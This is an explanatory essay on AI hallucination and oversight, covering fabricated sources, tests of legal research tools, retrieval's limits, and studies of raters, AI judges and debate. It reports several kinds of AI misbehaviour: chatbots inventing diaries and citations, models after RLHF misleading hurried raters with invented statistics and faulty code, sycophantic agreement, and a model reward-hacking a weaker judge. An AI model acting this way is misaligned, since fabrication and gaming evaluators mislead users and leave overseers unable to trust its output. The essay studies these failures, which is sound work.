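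This kind of writing takes much less work with a chatbot. Zhemao averaged about 20 articles a year and had to keep up a false identity. A language model could write 200 such articles in an afternoon, and many users already trust it, so it needs no false doctorate. No one has to intend a hoax, either. Sand asked an honest question and got an invented diary, along with more false material to support it.

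Exposing a fabrication also works less well when it comes from a chatbot. Zhemao's articles were public, so one sceptical novelist could warn every reader. Volunteers used Wikipedia's records of each account's edits to review her changes to more than 300 articles, and they deleted most of the hoaxes within the month. A chatbot usually gives its answer to one person in private. If Sand had not owned the diary, nobody else could have objected, and correcting the answer Sand received does not correct it for the next person who asks.

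## Legal research tools and niche questions: what search fixes and what it does not

One remedy for fabrication is retrieval, in which a program fetches documents from a search engine or database and adds them to the user's question. The model can then use their text as well as its memory. Many chatbots now search the web, and the two main American legal publishers sell research tools that search their own collections.

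### How retrieval works

A typical system splits its documents into passages. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds the best of them to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer that cites them.

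Retrieval should help most with simple facts that are rare in training data. A model working from memory may make up a plausible year when asked when a little-known case was decided. With retrieval, it only has to copy the year from the record.

Errors can still enter at every step. The search may return passages that resemble the question but are about something else. A passage may be on the right subject but out of date or from a court whose rulings don't apply. The model may also misread a good passage, or rely on its training instead when the two conflict.

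In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool sold by LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the search matched the invented judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname.

### The commercial tools in 2024

LexisNexis was then advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval had cut hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to nearly zero. Neither company had published evidence, so Magesh's team, from Stanford and Yale, tested these claims. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first results came out.

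The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so nobody could accuse them of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. LexisNexis's terms forbid automated queries, so the researchers pasted the questions by hand.

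They also graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so the term covers both existence errors and content errors. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources. A fourth person independently regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first three graders on 85.4% of them.

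| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Ask Practical Law AI made few errors mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. It searched only a library of articles by the company's own lawyers, which often contained nothing relevant.

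Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Doo v. Packwood* as refusing to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a particular building, when the court had reversed that finding. The tool also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

Some errors would have gotten past a lawyer who checked that the cited case existed and was still good law. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with a test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real, and LexisNexis's own symbol marked it as still valid, but the passage the tool relied on described an older ruling that the Supreme Court had since overturned.

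Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model wrote its answer and left out any case that Westlaw flags as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer left the overruled rule in and removed the citation that would have helped readers spot it.

The team could often work out what went wrong by comparing each answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. Poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. For instance, a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" brought up a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated concept. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant documents but misread them, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Better search would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

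The questions were deliberately hard, so the 17% to 33% range does not estimate how often lawyers get a wrong answer in ordinary use.

### What newer tests show

The figures are also more than two years old, although UNC Law Library still gave them as the current rates in June 2026. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. Westlaw's newer assistant, CoCounsel, was not in the study, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* advises reading the results with caution for that reason. The same article reports that in April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. This shows that errors still get through, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

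Independent tests of such products are rare. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the research, finds that the tests are published slowly while the products change quickly, and that no two tests measure the same task.

The company Vals AI has tested recent general models with search, though not the publishers' tools. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 413 questions on American law to 13 models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and CourtListener's free case-law collection, and open what they found. Practising attorneys wrote the questions and a checklist of about nine points for each, which took around four attorney-hours per question, or more than 1,600 hours in total. An answer passed only if it met every point on the checklist and every link led to the authority it named.

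The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions with search and 8.7% without. The pass rate understates the quality of the answers because an answer had to meet every point to pass. A model that met each of nine points 91% of the time would meet all nine only 43% of the time. Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available marks. Many of the failures were omissions, such as a missing statute, so the results don't suggest that legal tools have got worse since 2024.

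More searching did not bring better answers. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5% of the questions, while Opus 4.8 averaged 29 calls. Finding another document doesn't settle which authority prevails when two conflict. Across all models, the pass rate was 20.4% on questions that required reconciling several authorities, some of them in conflict, and 29.9% on the rest.

An answer can also be right for the wrong reasons. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and software, each working as an agent with search tools, on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. A separate model then checked each agent's working and answer for 27 kinds of error, including invented statutes, misapplied cases, missed exceptions and misread search results. The best combination, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs.

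This figure is not comparable with the 17% to 33% of 2024, because a long record of reasoning offers many chances to make one of 27 kinds of error, and because Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had failed it in all 24 attempts. The more useful result is that, on average, 68% of the runs in which agents got a fixed-answer question right still contained an error about the law. An answer key, the easiest way to mark such questions, would have missed all of these errors. They matter to a lawyer, who has to put the reasons in the brief, though they may not matter to a student who needs only the right option.

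*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing for this directly by asking whether an authority supports the claim for the court, date and type of proceeding in question. This standard is sensible but takes a lot of work to apply, and automatic checkers do poorly even on simpler versions of it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models asked to verify citations tend to accept ones that give the right case but the wrong page.

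### Following citations to their sources

Fan, Delsad and colleagues published *HALLUHARD*, a test covering law and other fields, in February 2026. They argue that search has made many older tests too easy. GPT-5 with search already gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and about 3% of that test's reference answers are thought to be faulty.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh's set. The research questions are based on arXiv papers, half with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. After the model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in turn, so each conversation has three answers. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

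An automatic judge, built on GPT-5-mini, then checks up to five claims from each answer. It searches for the cited source, downloads web pages and PDFs, and rules on whether the reference is real and correctly described and whether the source supports the claim. Earlier judges of this kind saw only search-engine snippets. In one conversation, a model cited the SimpleQA paper to support the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it required answers that would not change over time, which nobody could learn from the title.

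Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented software packages and functions and marks the whole answer as faulty if it finds one. To save money, the team ran only 100 of the questions in each of the other three areas.

| Area | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
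| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, with nearly all of the gain in research and medicine. It helped much less in law, where GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search than without. This may be because the legal questions often depend on well-known cases, which the models could already cite from memory. If so, the remaining errors would mostly be misinterpretations, like those of Westlaw's tool.

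In the three areas with citations, error rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because a model's earlier answers become part of its input and it may build on them. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 20% of the faulty references from its first answer in later answers, and Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. A reader who sees the same reference three times may take the repetition as confirmation.

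The newest models in the test came out in December 2025. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without search or reasoning, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, released four months earlier, so today's models probably do better than those in the table.

### What search removed and what it left

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. When a reference fails, the judge automatically fails the content too, since there is no source to support it. The last column below subtracts the reference failure rate from the content failure rate, which gives the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

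| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Content fails although the reference is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning mode) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. It also halved Opus 4.5's share of claims that misdescribe a real source, but barely changed GPT-5.2's. Among the claims that failed, the share with a sound reference rose with search from 54% to 76% for Opus 4.5 and from 62% to 88% for GPT-5.2. Search therefore leaves fewer errors, but a quick lookup would miss a larger share of them.

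The first column somewhat overstates existence errors because the judge fails a reference if any detail is wrong. For example, it rejected a real physics article because the model gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons why content errors persist. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so a model might have only a paper's title and abstract and guess the rest. Second, Claude cited encyclopaedic pages much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. If that explains the gap between them, some of Opus 4.5's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read. Those sources suit a reader who wants to check the answer, but they won't help with a fact that appears only in a research paper.

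### What the check cost

To test whether the judge was reliable, the team asked two graduate students to check ten of the research answers, which contained just over 120 claims. The students had to understand each cited paper before they could say whether it supported the claim. Fan and colleagues write that this took "around 10 hours for both annotators". Each student spent about five minutes on a claim if that means ten hours each, or about two and a half if it means ten hours between them.

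At either rate, checking the whole experiment by hand would take too long. The team tested 17 versions of the models, with up to 1,500 claims per version in each of the three areas with citations. At five minutes a claim, one person would need about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. At two and a half minutes, it would still take over a year and a half.

The automatic judge's searches cost about 11 cents for ten answers, plus the cost of running GPT-5-mini. In total, the judge cost about a third as much as using an OpenAI model with web search for the same job, and took about as long.

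| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Snippet-based judge with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three automatic judges did worse at checking content than at checking references, and content is also what takes a person the most time to check. If HalluHard's judge is wrong about 12% of claims, a measured error rate of 30% could mean a true rate anywhere from 18% to 42%. In practice, mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, and the team found both kinds. The judge sometimes required a source's exact wording and sometimes accepted a loose paraphrase. The sample is also small. A separate check on 100 legal claims found similar agreement, 94% on references and 86% on content,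 but the annotator was reviewing verdicts the judge had already given, which makes agreement more likely.

The judge accepts a reference only if it can find the source online. It rejected a genuine appeals court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, because its searches did not confirm the volume and page. It would also reject an accurate reference to a privately printed diary or a letter in an archive box. HalluHard mostly avoids this problem by asking about subjects with sources on the web, such as arXiv papers and published guidelines. Its figures therefore don't measure how much search would help with facts recorded only on paper. There is little reason to expect the same improvement for those facts, because a search engine can't fetch the documents.

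Two other features of the design affect the error rates. The judge downloads full texts but reads only the passages that seem most relevant, up to about 1,500 words, so it can miss support elsewhere in a long paper. Also, a claim that its source doesn't support may still be true. To decide whether to believe it, a reader would have to look for a better source, which the students did not have to do.

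### Rare items and invented ones

In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions to see when they abstain. Some questions were about real but obscure items, such as the dimensions of a painting by a little-known artist at a local gallery, or the DOI of a paper on blood plasma donors that only six other papers had cited. Others used the same wording to ask about invented paintings and papers. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the real ones.

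The team's explanation is that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, so the model has little basis for an answer and abstains. A rare but real item has usually left some trace, so a guess has some chance of being right, and ordinary training and testing reward such guesses. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained more often, especially on the rare items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

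This seems at odds with the HalluLens results, where models often described invented species as if they were real. HalluLens tested older models, which may explain most of the difference. But the explanation could also cover both results, because the invented species names recombined real ones, so each half of a name had appeared in the training data even though the whole name had not. A made-up painting by a made-up artist gives a model much less to recognise.

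The explanation remains a hypothesis, because the team did not measure how often each item appeared in the training data, which most developers keep secret. The invented titles may also have been recognizable as fakes. One was "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", while a title by the real artist was "Surface 6". A stronger test would use real items with known numbers of mentions, from none to many, and check whether false answers peak somewhere in between.

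If the pattern holds, it limits what we can learn from questions about invented things, which are the easiest to mark. To mark an answer about the obscure painting, someone has to find the gallery's record of its dimensions. A model could learn to decline questions about every invented title and still make up the size of the real painting, and a developer who tested only with invented titles would never find out.

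## When the people who rate answers cannot check them

Search gives a model better material to answer from, but whether it answers "I don't know" or guesses confidently depends largely on earlier training, much of which uses ratings from people. Like a judge or an archivist, those raters need far more effort to check a claim than the model needs to produce it, and they usually have only minutes per answer.

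Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns their opinions into a training signal in three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual method fits the scores to the choices with the formula

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

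Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like those that scored higher. People never see most of these answers.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves of it, and what the reward model predicts. Establishing correctness usually takes several experts with no time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training. Developers therefore train on the reward model's prediction and hope that it matches correctness.

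Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two answers about who designed a small town's market hall. One names an architect, gives the year 1884 and cites a page of the council minutes, all of it invented. The other says, truthfully, that the hall probably dates from the 1880s and that the model doesn't know the architect. The minutes are on paper in a county record office, so the rater can only compare how the answers look.

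Suppose raters check 10% of such pairs and always pick the true answer when they do. In the other 90%, they pick the confident answer seven times out of ten. The answer naming the invented architect then wins 63% of the comparisons, and the formula scores it 0.53 higher. For the true answer to score higher, raters would have to check more than about 29% of the pairs. Preferring confident answers is reasonable on common questions, where a confident model is usually right, but the reward model also applies that preference to obscure questions, such as who designed a market hall.

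### Hurried raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of a passage in that time.

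In the other task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program on their own tests. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers used three sources of reward. For the reading questions, one reward model imitated people's earlier verdicts on similar arguments, and another imitated votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests.

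| Task and reward | Change in answers approved, in percentage points | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier verdicts | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

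The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but raters found the later version's inventions more convincing. In one case, the later version supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. One faulty program passed all four tests a rater wrote but failed nearly three quarters of the full test set.

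Wen and colleagues did not set out to train misleading models. When they rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less, which suggests that the original reward was the cause. The models had seven billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, and Llama 2, used for the reading task, dates from 2023.

### The attempt to repeat it

The main challenge to this result is an ICLR 2026 paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They checked the code and found that the reading model had seen only the opening of each story during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models had not seen the story at all. In a rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

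Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions, so nobody knows whether their model's remaining wrong answers would have fooled more people.

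The critique greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to supply the documents a question depends on. But the flawed setup may be more realistic for niche facts. Neither the model nor the reward model has access to the council minutes, so training can't reward naming the right architect. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general point that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

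*Machine Bullshit* (2025) partly supports Wen's findings. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating, a large increase. Claims without evidence and other kinds of misleading language also became more common. But these results don't show that the evaluators got worse at spotting false answers, which was Wen's main result.

### Confident answers and agreeable ones

Tone affects how many errors raters notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error.

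| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers' own figures are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing.

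In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared error reports with a separate group's overall quality scores. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Answering "I don't know" when asked who designed the market hall therefore risks a lower score than inventing an architect.

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of ratings from the AI company Anthropic. They compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, but raters also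 favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. For a niche fact, though, an honest model often cannot give an explanation, so its answer will look more like the bare correction.

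A larger analysis suggests that agreement matters less. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right, in which case agreeing is not a fault.

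The exceptions depend on who does the rating. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. An AI model decided which claims were valid, so the analysis provides little evidence about claims that would take a specialist hours to check. There is stronger evidence that tone misleads raters about facts than that raters generally want flattery.

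### Expert raters

Hiring raters who know the subject may help, but they also need enough time and, for a niche fact, the source. The gap between Hosking's crowdworkers and researchers suggests that careful checkers find many more errors. But Wen's students could program, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF.

Raters would need a lot of time to check every claim. The Chatbot Arena reward model in Wen's experiment was trained on 38,716 comparisons between two answers. If each answer contained five checkable claims and each claim took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 32,000 hours, or sixteen years of full-time work for one person. At an hour per claim, it would take more than 190 years.

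Developers could have experts check a small sample of answers and let the reward model generalise from it. This works for errors that follow a pattern but not for isolated facts, because knowing who designed one market hall doesn't help predict who designed the next. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about birthdays. The reward model could at best learn a general rule from the sample, such as marking down precise details that come without a source.

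### AI judges

Using another AI model to rate answers costs far less than using people. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, also from ICLR 2026, found that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, although the usual justification for using them as raters is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, and they tended to miss small errors in nearly correct work. Giving them explicit criteria improved their accuracy.

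Those tests covered reasoning and programming. Facts are probably harder to check, since *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that AI verifiers helped less with factual recall than with logic and mathematics. The verifiers also tended to accept answers that resembled their own. Gemini Pro and ChatGPT both placed Sand's schoolgirl diarist in the battle of Saipan, so either might well have approved the other's account. A judge that can search is a separate case that belongs with training on retrieved evidence.

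Explicit criteria can also do harm if they reward the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a small model with AI judges whose instructions either stressed or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. The versions whose judges stressed these values wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

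Training a model to satisfy an AI judge creates the same incentive as training it to satisfy a hurried person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Without an answer key, developers would have seen only the rising approval.

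The team then added a critic and rewarded it for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the peak rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training used the true answers. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge mistook length for quality. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. In mathematics, the critic can point to a faulty step for the judge to examine, but an invented architect's name contains no such step.

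### Debate before a non-expert

A fuller version of this idea is debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend when an able opponent is looking for its flaws. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the judge can't tell which.

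*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used QuALITY stories that only the debaters could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and gave neither the debaters nor the judges a source text.

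| Experiment and judge | Accuracy without help | After hearing one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan, AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro, people | 41.3% | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% |
| Carro, GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | – | 90.4% |
| Carro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | – | 78.9% |

In Khan's experiment, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for training, because a model that learns to win debates would also help the judge find the truth.

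The judges did not read the story, but debaters could quote it to them, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it exactly matched the text. This exposed invented quotations, and the opponent could answer selective ones by quoting another passage. When a single adviser misled a judge, it was usually because the judge couldn't get the adviser to reveal the passage that would have settled the question.

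Without the quotations, AI judges did worse. Khan and colleagues explain that a debater on the wrong side could invent another version of the story, and the judge would have no way to tell. They expect debate to be useful only where debaters can point to evidence that somebody can verify, and warn that a model may know things it can't easily cite. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also attributes the success of such experiments to debaters revealing evidence from the hidden passage, and describes smaller gains over consultancy in other settings.

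Carro's experiment is closer to the situation of a judge who can't consult the source at all. People became significantly more accurate after a debate, but their accuracy was low to begin with, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. After the debate, they still chose the wrong one of two options more than 40% of the time. This comparison appears, from the percentages, to have included 92 judgements, too few to rule out that the true accuracy after debate was 50%, the same as guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted unequally, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

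The AI judges gained little in most settings, though they usually had less room to improve. GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance.

Even these claims are not strictly niche facts. Their topics were unfamiliar to the public, but enough people have written about them for Claude Opus 4.5, which played both debaters, to know the material. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky's team that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debaters don't have that advantage when a fact appears in no training data.

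Letting debaters search would help with some of these facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), debaters could quote reference sources and had to give a web address for each quote. Court cases already work similarly, which is how the invented citations in *Leiske* were discovered. But if two models argue about whether a letter exists in an unscanned archive box, neither can quote the box's contents. Unless somebody opens the box, the judge would have to choose by how convincing each side sounds.

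## When readers could check an answer but do not

An ordinary reader of a chatbot's answer, unlike a paid rater, decides alone whether to check it. Often a check is possible, because the source is online or a specialist will look into the matter for a fee. Skipping it can still be sensible. Suppose a claim has a chance p of being false, relying on it if it is false would cost L, and finding out costs c. Checking pays when

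p × L > c

which is the same as saying that p is greater than c/L.

Suppose a false claim would cost its reader $2,000. A $50 check is worth paying for if the claim has more than a 2.5% chance of being false, but a specialist who charges $1,500 is worth hiring only if that chance exceeds 75%. These thresholds apply if the reader would otherwise use the claim unchecked, but the reader could also leave it out. If the claim has a 70% chance of being false, using it unchecked costs $1,400 on average, so a reader who can't afford the specialist should leave it out unless it is worth more than that.

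Under the rule, a more accurate model can leave more errors undetected. Suppose the $50 check is perfect and the model is wrong 5% of the time. The reader checks every claim and catches every error. With a better model that is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss falls to $40 a claim, which is less than the check costs, so the reader checks nothing and misses two false claims in every hundred. The reader is still better off, losing $4,000 per hundred claims instead of spending $5,000 to check them all.

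This jump depends on the check being all or nothing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reader who decides how long to look. The chance of finding an error that is there rises with the minutes spent, quickly at first and then more slowly. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes R, and L is now in minutes too, then the best plan for a reader who checks at all lets errors through at a fixed rate:

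share of answers with an undetected error = κ / (L − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, the share of answers with undetected errors is 0.85%. The reader spends about 12 minutes checking each answer if the model is wrong 10% of the time and about four minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time, but the share is the same in both cases. Better models save the reader time without changing the number of undetected errors, until the model's error rate drops below 0.85% and the reader stops checking. Looking up a case in a database is close to all or nothing, while reading a long paper for a sentence that may not be there is closer to Lijo's version.

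Both versions assume that the reader knows p, but the only way to learn it is to check. By the standard formula that Lijo uses, 95% confidence that a model is wrong less than 2.5% of the time takes 119 checks in a row without an error. That costs $5,950 at $50 a check and $178,500 at the specialist's rate. Most readers will go by impression instead. In Lijo's example, a reader who thinks a fairly unreliable model errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes a task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors, while a reader who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. A more capable AI improves the joint result if users judge it accurately, but can worsen it over some range if they overrate it and reduce their own effort too much.

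### When somebody else bears the loss

Now suppose that the reader would bear only $200 of the $2,000 loss, and a client or a later reader would bear the rest. A $50 check then saves the reader money only when the claim has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. With a model that is wrong 30% of the time, the reader still checks everything, at a total cost of $50 a claim. With a better model that is wrong 20% of the time, the reader stops checking, because the reader's own expected loss is only $40 a claim. The expected loss for everyone together is $400. Giving up checking saved money overall when the reader bore the whole loss, but here it multiplies the total cost by eight, even though the reader has acted sensibly. Hannah Payne was in the position of the person who bears the rest of the loss when a prosecutor filed unchecked citations.

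Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general version. Their worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI, but cares less about failure than the employer does. In one illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, yet handing over the task unchecked can still suit the worker because it saves effort. A more capable AI can make this worse for people who are poor at spotting errors, because more of them hand over work they would have done better themselves.

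The employer in the model can improve matters by rewarding the checking itself, which requires observing it. Software can record that someone opened a source, but not whether they read the passage carefully.

### Cheaper checks in a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond to the effort of checking in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Most earlier experiments had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers at least as often when it explains them as when it doesn't. The team suspected that reading the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task.

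They ran five studies with 731 people hired online. Each person saw mazes with four possible exits and had to pick the right exit. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was correct 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. They measured over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. In the table, a positive estimate means the change reduced over-reliance.

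| Change | People | Estimated reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added, easy maze | 170 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path added, medium maze | 170 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path added, hard maze | 170 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
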